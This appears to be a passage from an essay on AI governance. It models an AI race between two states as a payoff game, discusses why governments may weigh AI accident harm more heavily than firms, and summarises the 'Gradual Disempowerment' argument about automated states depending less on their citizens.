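Suppose that whenever either of two states restrains its developers, both gain 6 from the lower risk of disaster. A state loses 1 by restraining its developers. If only one state does so, it loses another 8 by falling behind, and the other state gains 3 by getting ahead.

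| Payoff to the first state | Second state restrains | Second state doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First state restrains | 11 | −3 |
| First state doesn't | 9 | 0 |

Each state does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Against a restrained rival, it receives 11 for restraint and 9 for racing, while against a racing rival it receives −3 for restraint and 0 for racing. In this case, fear causes the race, and reliable inspections could end it. But if getting ahead is worth 6, a state that races against a restrained rival receives 12. Each will then race even if it fully trusts the other, and both will end up with 0 when they could have had 11. The states would then need some way to punish cheating as well as inspections.

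The two-layer argument usually treats these two cases as the same. An incident channel and regular dialogue can help in the first case but do little in the second.

Models like this one leave out that a government, unlike a firm, has reason to count harm to its citizens even when no company would have to pay for it. In the earlier example of rare harm to outsiders, the owners would reject a $10 million precaution because they bore only $1 million of the $100 million in expected yearly damage. If 60% of that damage would fall on people in the company's own country, the government's expected loss is $60 million, and the precaution is a good investment for it. Anarchy can cancel this extra reason for caution only if the government expects falling behind to cost more than $50 million a year.

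But governments may misjudge that loss. A seven-week lead could be worth very little if the follower can soon catch up, yet officials who hear mainly from developers and generals may overestimate its value. Rendall argues that leaders also compete at home. After the break-ins of 2026, a politician might lose more votes by ignoring AI accidents than by letting China move slightly ahead.

### If states no longer need their people

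In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues (2025) raise a longer-term worry about competition between states. They argue that governments and economies serve people partly because they need people's labour, taxes and military service. If AI can do this work and fight wars, states will depend less on their citizens. States that keep people in important roles may fall behind states that replace them with AI. People could then lose influence over their own institutions without any AI system trying to seize power.

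The European rulers Tilly studied had to bargain with the people who supplied their money and soldiers, so military competition helped create representative institutions. Kulveit and colleagues expect automation to weaken that connection. They compare a state funded by AI revenue to one funded by oil, whose rulers can pay for police and an army without much support from taxpayers.

Norway shows that oil revenue need not make a government unresponsive. It was already a democracy when it found oil, and its citizens kept control of the money. Countries that already have strong courts and elections might keep control of revenue from AI in the same way. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that Norway still needs Norwegians as workers, officials and police, whereas a fully automated state might not need its citizens for these jobs.

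Another reply is that AI systems that faithfully do what their users want could help citizens understand policy, organize and defend their interests. But such systems would also serve ministries and companies, which would still be under pressure to replace slower human workers, so making each system obedient doesn't determine whose orders will matter most.

The danger also depends on speed. If states that replaced their people grew 5 percentage points a year faster than others, their share of world output would take about 88 years to rise from 10% to 90%. At 20 points, it would take about 22 years. Imitation could be faster, since a government that feared falling behind could automate its army and administration within a decade. But that would be a political decision, and voters could oppose it while their government still needed their consent.
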